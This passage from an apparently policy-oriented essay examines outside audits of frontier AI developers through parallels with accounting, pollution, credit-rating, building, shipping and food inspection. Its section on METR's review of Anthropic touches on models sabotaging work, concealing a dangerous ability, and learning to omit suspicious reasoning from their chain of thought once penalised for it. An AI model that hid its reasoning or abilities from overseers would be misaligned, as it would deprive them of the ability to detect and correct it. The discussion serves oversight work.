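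Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, for much the same reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to. They add that a company may change a safety filter the week after a test, and that components that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. Auditors would therefore examine the company's governance and its use of computing hardware as well as its models. Unexplained computing time, for example, might point to an undisclosed training run.

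How much an auditor can rule out depends on time and access. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that are very uncertain:

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to versions of one system, some with safeguards off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
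| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of how key systems work; safety files and decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
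| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident hardware records; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The AAL-1 recommendation is in tension with their argument for looking at the whole company, since they accept that an AAL-1 audit reveals relatively little about it. AAL-3 auditors are much like resident examiners, though they can't issue orders. They stay for years and choose where to look, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports.

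The audit would run much like an accounting audit. A contract fixes the scope, and the auditors ideally write down their tests and pass marks before they see any results. They collect evidence and show the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. They then report what they covered, what they left out, their level of assurance and their conclusions. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditors confirm is fair.

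A yearly audit opinion would go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the settings of live systems. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version, and the conclusion would lapse or be downgraded if those conditions changed materially. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

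In January 2026, practice fell far short of this. Most outside assessors could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. They seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some companies changed the model during an evaluation. Contracts were confidential and varied from case to case. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for assessing a developer's internal processes or risk culture. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027. OpenAI has since offered its embedded assessors deeper technical access.

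### METR's review of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. No law required the report or METR's review.

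METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. From 20 August, a small METR team read the unredacted draft and discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact others privately, but when METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's.

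Anthropic revised parts of the report after METR followed up on one of its answers. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This mattered because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out, and Anthropic's case relied partly on the model's inability to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

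METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Three of its significant objections remained unresolved, but they did not change that conclusion. METR also judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable, which gave readers an outside opinion on the passages they could not see.

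The exercise shows that an outsider with modest access can correct a company's account of itself. It is weaker evidence of whether the company follows its rules, because METR was reviewing an argument about a model. METR's closest check on compliance was to ask whether any employee had reported a breach, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has since examined Anthropic's account of a later model, and METR (2026) also reviewed the company's assessment of risks from automated AI research.

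### Where an auditor has to stop

A listed company fears a bad audit opinion mainly because the SEC won't accept accounts that receive one. An AI developer that received a bad opinion could carry on as before unless a law attached some consequence, such as a ban on releasing the model or a duty to send the report to a regulator. Publicity would add some pressure, and so would worried customers if the model were used outside the company.

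The auditor is also limited by the audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They would let auditors go beyond the developer's own framework, apply industry best practice and widen the scope in response to what they find. As with an examiner, though, the company could more easily dispute findings made this way.

NTIA suggested, as one criterion, that auditors check whether someone with enough authority who is not directly involved in developing or running a system reviews it internally. This would suit the invented case, where the team lead waived the cyber test on their own.

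### Would an audit find the skipped test?

Whether an audit catches the problem depends first on what the company claims. If it claims only to test every model before public release, the claim is true, and the auditor would correctly sign a clean opinion. An AAL-1 audit of the finished model would probably miss the problem too.

If the claim also covers internal launches and there were 40 that year, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a one in four chance of picking the one launch made without the test. An auditor who picks by risk might be less likely to find it, because a small upgrade to a model that had already passed looks routine. Sampling is better at finding repeated lapses than a single one. If team leads had skipped the test for five launches, a random 10 would include at least one of them about 78% of the time.

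The auditor could do better by comparing the launch and test dates of all 40 models, which takes little work if the company's list is complete. Or the auditor could follow one launch from start to finish, as in the payments example, and notice that the system lets a team lead give staff access to a model with no test result. This would reveal the weakness even in a year when no team lead had done so.

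Late detection is harder to fix. If the lead skipped the test in February and the auditors began work after the end of the year, they would discover the omission at least ten months later, long after the model went on sale. Auditors at AAL-3, who review safety exceptions as they happen and can read relevant internal messages, might see the engineer's objection within days.

Even then, the company could amend its claim to say that it ran the test before 39 of its 40 internal launches. The amended claim would be accurate, so the auditor could give it a clean opinion. The board, or a regulator if the law required that it receive the report, would have to decide whether team leads should keep the power to waive a test.

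## When the audited company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor who finds the one launch made without its cyber test still has to decide whether to report it, and the company that the finding would embarrass usually decides whether to rehire the auditor. This problem affects every client-paid checker, meaning one that the checked company chooses and pays.

### What leniency is worth

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem and expects to lose the client by reporting it. Let V be the future profit from keeping the client, p the chance that somebody later discovers the auditor's silence, and L what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages, licences and other clients. The auditor has a financial incentive to stay silent when V is greater than p × L.

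Suppose, hypothetically, that a client is worth $10 million in future profit to its auditor, and the penalty for keeping quiet about a problem is $50 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so an auditor who cares only about money gains $7.5 million by keeping quiet. With a 25% chance, the expected penalty is $12.5 million and keeping quiet loses $2.5 million. The auditor breaks even at 20%. Even a large penalty won't deter such an auditor if detection is unlikely enough.

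An honest report doesn't always lose the client, though. If the company would drop the auditor only one time in five, the expected loss from honesty is $2 million, and even a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter a lenient report. But a lenient auditor can also save the cost of doing the work, because a conclusion agreed in advance needs no evidence.

Each of the usual reforms changes a different part of this calculation:

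| Reform | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor, for example at random | V falls, because the company can't drop the auditor or reward it with more work | The company can still offer a bribe or a job |
| A fixed fee from a common pool | The company can't pay more for a better report, and the fee covers the work | The auditor pockets the money and does no more than before |
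| Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the work | p rises | The second check can't show that the first was wrong |
| Liability or loss of licence | L rises | Nobody detects the leniency, or the auditor is too small to pay |
| Compulsory rotation | V falls, because fewer years of fees remain | The company also picks the successor, who knows less |

Letting a company choose and pay its auditor can matter even when the auditor is honest. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that an auditor deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even by trying. If so, better incentives might do little, which an experiment can test.

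### Gujarat's pollution audits

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran that experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required the state's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

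The scheme's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

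The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they drew each plant's auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

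Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems directly.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

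Under the old rules, auditors passed 93% of plants on chimney dust, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit. Even under the new rules, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), so the reform reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new rules. Its skills and habits were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rules, not from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

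About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to that figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This may be because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

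Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced all the reforms at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they doubt that the reforms would work well alone. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors over a longer period. Research money funded the central pool, so the experiment didn't test whether the industry would have paid into it.

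### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The Gujarat back-checks worked because someone else could repeat each reading a few days later and tell whether the first was right. Parts of an AI audit can be checked the same way: a second auditor can recount the launches or rerun the cyber test on a saved copy of the model. If the first auditor reported that all 40 launches had a test and the second finds that only 39 did, the first was wrong, and a bonus or penalty can depend on that.

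Suppose instead that the auditor concludes that the company gives its safety staff enough authority, or that its list of ways a model might escape is reasonably complete. Two careful auditors could disagree about either conclusion, so a second opinion can't prove that the first was lenient. Reviewers can still check whether the evidence on file supports the conclusion, as American inspectors of accounting firms do. This check catches an auditor who did no work, but not one who did the work and interpreted the results generously. For judgements about governance, p therefore stays low no matter how many audits reviewers re-examine, and it matters more who picks the auditor.

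Frontier AI also differs in scale. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so auditors were easy to assign by lot and a firm could survive losing a client. Auditing a plant took about three days a year, while an auditor needs months to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Accurate reports would probably change little at an AI developer unless officials acted on them, since the plants in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where they had reason to fear the regulator.

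### Enron and Wirecard

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given its aggressive accounting. In a record of the meeting, one partner wrote that the fees could reach $100 million a year. The firm kept Enron as a client. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its transactions, the firm took him off Enron matters.

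Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated several years of profits by more than $500 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, too little to justify risking the firm's existence, but the people who dealt with Enron had different incentives from the firm as a whole. The partner in charge of a huge account has much of a career invested in it, while colleagues everywhere share the loss if the firm collapses. Fines on a firm may therefore deter its partners less than their size suggests.

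The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced V by barring auditors from selling their audit clients some other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design. It also makes the lead partner leave an account after five years. The new inspections of audit firms, described earlier, raised p. But the audited company still pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

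Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after EY, its auditor for about a decade, refused to sign its latest accounts. EY could not confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts existed. The Financial Times reported that for three earlier years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting the usual confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients.

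Wirecard is weaker evidence against client payment than it looks, because Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, did no better. In 2019 BaFin banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists who were investigating the company. Another client-paid firm, KPMG, helped expose the fraud. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it to examine the allegations, and it reported in April 2020 that it could not verify a large part of the company's business. KPMG had a narrow question to answer, investors were waiting for its findings, and it had no earlier audit opinions on Wirecard to defend.

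### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, but since then the bonds' issuers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

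Mistaken forecasts of house prices could explain much of that, so the more useful studies compare ratings of the same borrower. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, which let Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

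Duflo and colleagues describe two other studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake. This is the effect of V in the calculation. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex debt packages. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently knew enough to rate these packages better, which makes honest error a less convincing explanation.

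In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, so that a fee would no longer depend on the issuer liking the rating. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers of complex securities, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

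### The case for letting the client pay

Defenders of client payment argue that an auditor's signature is worth buying only if outsiders believe it. An auditor that covers for one client risks losing the others, so its potential loss grows with the number of clients it has. DeAngelo made this argument in 1981 to explain why large accounting firms might do better audits.

There is some evidence that an auditor's reputation has financial value. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after the firm admitted destroying Enron documents, and fell most for clients of its Houston office. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), however, attributed much of the drop to other news that affected the same industries. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also point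 out that in the United States, having very few audit firms in the market did not keep reporting reliable without public oversight.

Liability adds to the threat, though it often comes late. In 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle American government claims over ratings it had issued before 2008, without admitting to breaking the law. After Wirecard, Germany raised the limit on what auditors of listed companies owe for negligence from €4 million to €16 million. Both limits are tiny compared with the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard.

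Defenders of this arrangement have a stronger case when they oppose compulsory rotation of audit firms. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, when the auditor knows it least, and found no sign that long relationships made fraud more likely. Most of the largest audit firms told the Government Accountability Office in 2003 that a change of firm would raise first-year audit costs by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in giving a high estimate, but a new auditor does have a lot to learn about a client. Changing the individual partner looks more useful. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts just before and just after a compulsory change of partner, perhaps because the outgoing partner expected a successor to read the file.

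The Gujarat audits suggest why rotation alone works poorly. Auditors falsely passed 29% of readings even though the three-year limit was in force throughout. Because the plants also chose the next auditor, lenient firms could count on more work, and a firm known for strictness would have struggled to find any.

### Few developers and few evaluators

The argument from reputation works best for an auditor with many clients. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an AI evaluator that displeases one of them loses a tenth or more of the American market, and the other developers will probably learn why.

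The evaluators are also small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. This limits L, because a nonprofit with twenty employees could not pay a $50 million penalty and would close. Lawmakers may reduce L further. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would license private bodies to audit frontier models and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Few small evaluators would take the work without some protection, but under the draft a lenient auditor would mainly risk being caught and losing its licence.

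Developers also control access to their models, which evaluators may want more than money. Even an evaluator that lives on donations and charges the developer nothing needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warned that this could make assessors soften their conclusions. In October, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on bills about AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). She named no evaluator and no softened finding, so her account is evidence that evaluators feel this pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure has changed their conclusions.

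Some terms developers have sought would increase that pressure. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October included a ban on evaluators working inside two developers at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave each embedded evaluator with one main client. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides have established a working relationship. A new evaluator would thus have to earn its independence from the company it examines. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it does redact confidential information.

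Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Accenture has sold services based on Anthropic's models since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025. It is much larger than METR and could easily absorb the loss of an evaluation contract, but a quarrel with an important supplier would hurt it. Kalkar and colleagues, who also work for evaluation organizations, would apply the logic of Sarbanes-Oxley to AI and bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they check. A rule that covered only such sales would miss Accenture's interest in selling Anthropic's product to others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a broader minimum, under which evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer and no pay or other reward that depends on the result.

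Evaluators have written their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR and Transluce. Joe Bak-Coleman, a persistent critic, finds large gaps in them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the forum's check on employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules cannot deal with the promise of future access. He also complains that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced the overlapping boards, shared charitable funders and former AI company staff among the member organizations. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a report, and some donors give because they fear AI, which might push an evaluator towards alarm. But his point about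 job offers is good, because a developer can pay an evaluator's employee far more than any audit fee would bring in, and no rule about the evaluator's contract would affect that. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

Several people want developers to stop paying their evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Kalkar and colleagues would have the pool's administrator choose the evaluator as well. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick someone else. They would also bar extra pay for finding more failures, because that would bias evaluators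 in the opposite direction. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, but an administrator could do the same only for findings that someone can re-measure. Brundage and colleagues thought there was too little evidence on the alternatives to recommend any one payment model.

Assigning auditors at random would also be harder than in Gujarat, because evaluators specialize. Apollo Research mostly tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio studies biological risks. For some subjects, an administrator might find only one or two qualified candidates, and one of them might have staff who recently worked for the developer.

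A cheaper step is to let several evaluators examine the same developer. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for this in an open letter in September, along with access equal to that of the company's own safety staff. An evaluator who leaves out a serious problem then risks having another report it, which raises p without a new agency. This would help less if all the evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill. A common pool has a similar weakness, because an evaluator with a guaranteed fee can still do nothing if the developer refuses access.

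## What happened when private certifiers replaced government inspectors

Some governments have gone beyond requiring audits and let private certifiers take over inspections that officials used to do. These cases are useful evidence because public inspectors worked in the same industries, sometimes alongside private certifiers, and often failed too. A private certifier's failure counts against private certification only if a public inspector would probably have done better.

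### Builders who choose their inspector

In England, councils used to check most new buildings against the national building regulations. The Building Act 1984 let builders hire a private firm instead. The firm checks the plans, visits the site and issues the final certificate, while the council keeps the power to take a builder to court. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the Grenfell Tower fire, reports that the National House Building Council (NHBC) was the only private inspector until 1997 and that about 80 firms now compete with some 250 council departments. The NHBC also sells warranties on new homes.

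The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017 after flames spread through combustible cladding that contractors had added in a refurbishment. The local council inspected that refurbishment itself, so the fire is poor evidence against private inspectors. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which reported in 2024, found that the council's surveyor had too much work, too little training and a very limited understanding of the cladding's dangers. The council also owned the tower, and the inquiry panel believes a council has an inherent conflict of interest when it inspects its own building projects.

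The inquiry also criticised private inspection, concluding that NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings. Councils now had to compete for clients too, and the inquiry found that many of those clients had come to see building control "primarily as a source of advice and assistance". The English record doesn't offer a clean comparison of public and private inspection, because the private market also changed how public inspectors behaved.

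According to the panel, competition weakened inspection because firms cut their fees to win work, and lower fees paid for fewer visits. In 2012 and 2013, the government dropped several rules that had required builders to notify the council at key stages, which left more to negotiation. The panel heard of house extensions that inspectors saw only at completion, when structural defects were no longer visible. A private firm can't order a builder to stop. It has to hand the job back to the council and lose the client, and the panel heard that some firms delayed doing this. Other firms charged too little and went out of business, leaving councils with half-finished projects. The panel's evidence comes mostly from people in the industry and includes no defect rates for private and council inspectors, so it is better evidence about incentives than about results.

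Since the Building Safety Act 2022, developers of high-rise homes and other higher-risk buildings have had to get approval from a new public regulator, which has often taken months longer than its 12-week target. For other buildings, the Building Control Independent Panel wants new public bodies to assign an inspector to each project according to competence, capacity and risk, for a set fee. Private firms would still do much of the work. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepts the panel's diagnosis but promises only further analysis, with consultation where required, so most builders can still choose their inspector.

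The panel also found one kind of private certification effective, in which gas and electrical installers in England certify their own work. It says this works because regulators license each installer and periodically reassess their competence. The government later extended self-certification to other trades, with weaker and less consistent oversight. The panel says bad insulation work under these schemes has led to serious illness and deaths.

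### Australia and New Zealand

From the 1990s, Australian states let private building surveyors, often called certifiers, do inspections that councils had done. In 2017 the country's building ministers asked Shergold and Weir, a former senior civil servant and a lawyer, to find out why so many new buildings had dangerous cladding, leaks and weak roofs. *Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir, 2018) reported that until recently there had been almost no effective public oversight of commercial building. Private surveyors had done most of the limited supervision that took place, and critics doubted that they were independent of the builders. But Shergold and Weir also heard that the public regulators lacked money, skills or both. They relied on 55 meetings and earlier reviews, and did not test whether privately certified buildings were worse than those certified by councils.

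According to the ACT Hansard, a speaker told a committee in Canberra about a builder who knew a "very easy" certifier who "got heaps of work". This is hearsay about one certifier, but it is a rare description of certifiers competing by being lenient from someone who had been a customer.

The Australian Building Codes Board's *Integrity of private building surveyors and their role in enforcement* (2021) proposed national rules in response. Only the landowner could appoint the surveyor, and nobody could transfer the job to another surveyor without the government's consent. Surveyors could not certify buildings they had helped to design. They could order work to stop, and would commit an offence if they failed to report fraudulent documents or dangerous work within a set time, such as 48 hours. These rules are sensible, but the owner would still pick and pay the surveyor. This protects people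 building their own homes much more than it protects buyers of new flats, because the developer usually owns the land during construction.

New South Wales went further after residents had to leave two Sydney apartment blocks, Opal Tower in December 2018 and Mascot Towers in June 2019. The state appointed a building commissioner, and a 2020 law let his office inspect unfinished apartment blocks, order repairs and withhold the certificate that developers need before anyone can move in. The power to withhold the certificate gives officials a lot of influence because by then the developer has spent the money and wants to complete its sales. That influence is not yet evidence that the reforms have reduced defects.

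Individual owners have a harder time. NSW Government's *The house with no piers* (2023) reviewed the case of owners who had fought their builder through a tribunal and an appeal. It found that the weight of evidence showed the builder had acted incompetently and unprofessionally, and the state said it would investigate both the builder and the certifier.

New Zealand provides a better baseline because a 1991 law let private certifiers compete with councils. Over the next decade, builders put up tens of thousands of homes that leaked and rotted, and both private certifiers and councils had approved some of them. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the damage would cost NZ$11.3 billion. When insurers stopped covering leaks, major private certifiers closed, and many owners sued the councils because nobody else could pay. Parliament ended private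 certification in 2004.

### Ships

Classification societies are private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register in London, that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Their original customers were insurers. International treaties make the state whose flag a ship flies responsible for the ship's safety. Many of these states employ few inspectors, so they let classification societies inspect the ships and issue the official certificates. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, and can switch to another.

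In December 1999 the *Erika*, an old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had moved it to the Italian classification society RINA the year before, and RINA had surveyed it weeks before it sank. Three years later the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker certified by the American Bureau of Shipping, broke up off north-west Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes.

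French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and made it share liability for about €200 million in damages, and France's highest court upheld the result in 2012. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York for about $1 billion but lost, also in 2012, because an appeals court found no evidence of reckless conduct. A society's liability for a bad survey depends heavily on where victims can sue.

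The European Union responded by auditing the societies that work for member states' fleets, and it can fine a society or withdraw its recognition. Governments also inspect the ships. Under an agreement European states made in Paris in 1982, port inspectors board foreign ships more than 15,000 times in a typical year and detain unsafe ones until they are repaired. The shipowner can't choose these inspectors, who work for the country the ship is visiting.

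The port authorities publish detention figures for each classification society. They count a detention against a society only if the fault concerns something it had certified, and they rate its performance as low if its detention rate is clearly above 2%. The largest societies usually have rates well below 1%. All are paid by their clients, so client payment doesn't necessarily make a certifier perform badly. A society's figures also depend on its customers, since owners of neglected ships have reason to look for an undemanding society.

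Port inspections are used to rank ships' certifiers, and they also seem to improve the ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found that deficiencies reported in Swedish port inspections fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that drop could be chance, because a ship inspected when its condition is unusually bad will tend to look better next time.

Government surveyors have missed obvious dangers on ships too. The American coal carrier *Marine Electric* sank off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 of its 34 crew. The Coast Guard and the American Bureau of Shipping had both passed the ship despite holes in its hatch covers.

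### Food audits before two deadly outbreaks

In the United States, government inspectors visited food plants infrequently and farms almost never, so supermarkets and food manufacturers began to require audits of their suppliers, although food law did not transfer inspections to private auditors. The supplier usually hired and paid the auditor.

In 2008, a private auditor gave the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, a "superior" rating. That autumn and winter, salmonella from the company's peanut products made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. Investigators found that the company had shipped products after its own tests had detected salmonella. Its chief executive was later sentenced to 28 years in prison. State inspectors had also visited the plant repeatedly in the preceding years and recorded mostly minor problems.

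The food company Nestlé did better than both. It sent its staff to Blakely in 2002, judged that the plant was not controlling hazards such as salmonella, and refused to buy from it. Nestlé's inspectors were private, but they worked for a buyer whose products were at risk. The comparison is imperfect because the visit took place six years before the outbreak.

Jensen Farms in Colorado paid for an audit in July 2011 and scored 96 out of 100, days before the first people fell ill from listeria in its cantaloupes. The outbreak killed 33 people. According to congressional investigators, the auditor had noted that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant but took off no points, because federal guidance only recommended disinfectant. The audit's checklist left out the main danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible, had never inspected the farm.

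Congress had passed a food safety law in December 2010, largely in response to the peanut outbreak. It requires the FDA to inspect high-risk food plants more often and sets up a voluntary system of accredited auditors for foreign suppliers. These auditors must make unannounced visits and tell the FDA when they find a serious danger, even though the supplier is their client.

### Meat plants and hospitals

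By law, federal inspectors examine every carcass in America's larger slaughterhouses. They long relied on sight, touch and smell, which don't reveal bacteria. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box gave hundreds of people E. coli infections and killed four children, although the meat had come from plants with government inspectors on duty.

In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture began a pilot in which company employees took over sorting carcasses, removing diseased and damaged ones before an inspector saw them. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 an appeals court ruled that federal inspectors had to examine the carcasses themselves, not just watch company staff do it. The department therefore kept one inspector at the end of each line and moved others to checking hygiene and test records.

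Cates and colleagues (2001) compared volunteer chicken plants before and after the change, and judged the new system equivalent to the old one and in some respects better. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office warned that the department's own evaluation of the chicken pilot used data from only two short periods. Plants that volunteer may also be better run than the rest. The department offered the new system to all poultry plants in 2014.

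The evidence from hog plants is less reassuring. The department's inspector general found in 2013 that three of the pilot's five hog plants were among the ten hog plants nationwide with the most safety violations. But inspectors who no longer sort carcasses have more time to find violations elsewhere, so a higher count doesn't prove that those plants were dirtier.

Continuous public inspection has also failed. In 2024, listeria from a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia killed ten people. State inspectors, working under a federal agreement, had recorded 69 violations there in the previous year, including mould and insects, without stopping production. As at Silicon Valley Bank, officials had documented the problems but had not forced the company to fix them.

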